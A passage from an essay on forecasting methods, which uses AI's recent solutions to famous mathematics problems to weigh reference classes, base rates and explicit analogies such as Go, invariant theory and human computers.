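For most of history, both factors depended on a limited supply of mathematicians. Binder estimates that one mathematical paper takes about 0.37 years of full-time research, and treats this as a rough minimum for solving a famous problem. At an assumed $100,000 a year per researcher, that comes to $37,000. For nine problems with usable data, he estimates that the computing for a successful AI solution cost $110 on average. He calls his estimates highly uncertain, and he leaves out expensive exceptions, such as the $2.7 million solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Even if each success took ten failed attempts at the same price, the total is about $1,200. Once attempts were that cheap and a fair share of them succeeded, a rate based on the work of human mathematicians no longer applied.

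Hájek's point that every probability needs a condition applies here. The chance that a famous problem is solved in a given year may still be about 1% if only people work on it. Some forecasters used that figure for 2026, when people were no longer the only ones working on such problems.

By the summer of 2025, forecasters could have used a better reference class, the mathematical tests that AI companies were trying hard to pass. AI had beaten expectations on the MATH benchmark and had just reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. A forecaster who counted such cases would have expected surprises in research mathematics too. But it is easier to pick the right class in hindsight. The same forecaster might have put green hydrogen in a class of technologies that companies were spending heavily on, and expected its price to fall much faster than it did.

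Mixing classes would have offered some protection. Suppose that in May 2026 a forecaster put 95% of the weight on the old rate and 5% on the class of AI tests. Suppose also that the second class implied a 50% chance of at least four solutions in six months. The combined forecast would be

0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.027

This is still a poor forecast, but the probability is more than ten times what the old rate alone would give. After the fourth solution, the forecaster's weight on the class of AI tests would rise from 5% to about 93%, and the forecaster would have been ready for most of the other 28.

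The misses count mainly against the reference classes people chose, or against giving one class all the weight. In the conflict, private-equity and tournament studies, people who used past cases generally did better than people who didn't, and in the 2022 tournament, extending trends was hard to beat. These successes came in subjects where the causes stayed much the same. If defenders of base rates could blame the class after every miss, no result could count against the method, so this defence works only if forecasters name their classes and weights before they know the answers.

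### Forecasts without a stated analogy

Hardly any forecasts record the analogies behind them, which makes it hard to compare analogies by their results. Two people can give the same probability for opposite reasons, so a good score doesn't show which analogy led to it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, but the scores don't show whether they were thinking of chess programs, earlier AI disappointments or no analogy at all. Dewar's 1998 forecast, based on the history of print, is a rare exception because he wrote down both the comparison and the predictions.

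Some statements about AI make their analogy explicit but are hard to test. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". He gave no starting date or measure of size. If the Industrial Revolution took a century, AI's version would take ten years, but people could disagree about when those ten years began.

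In its first three rounds, LEAP collected 1.7 million words in which people explained their forecasts. Researchers could mark every explanation that mentions electricity, the internet or earlier tests of AI, and check whether those forecasts score better than the rest as the questions resolve. That would show only a correlation, as with the boxes that forecasters ticked in the Good Judgment Project. To learn whether analogies improve forecasts, LEAP could randomly assign some of its panel to use structured analogies.

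Mathematics would be a good subject for such a test, because people are already comparing its future with several historical cases. Binder thinks the closest parallel may be the experience of professional Go players after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best of them, though he points out that Go players can still compete with one another. He also mentions invariant theory, a branch of algebra that faded after Hilbert solved its main problems, and the human computers who did calculations for a living until machines replaced them. The Go comparison suggests that universities would have about as many research mathematicians in 2036 as they do now, while the comparison with human computers suggests very few. Invariant theory is harder to apply, because its experts could move to other parts of mathematics, whereas AI is now solving problems in most of those too.
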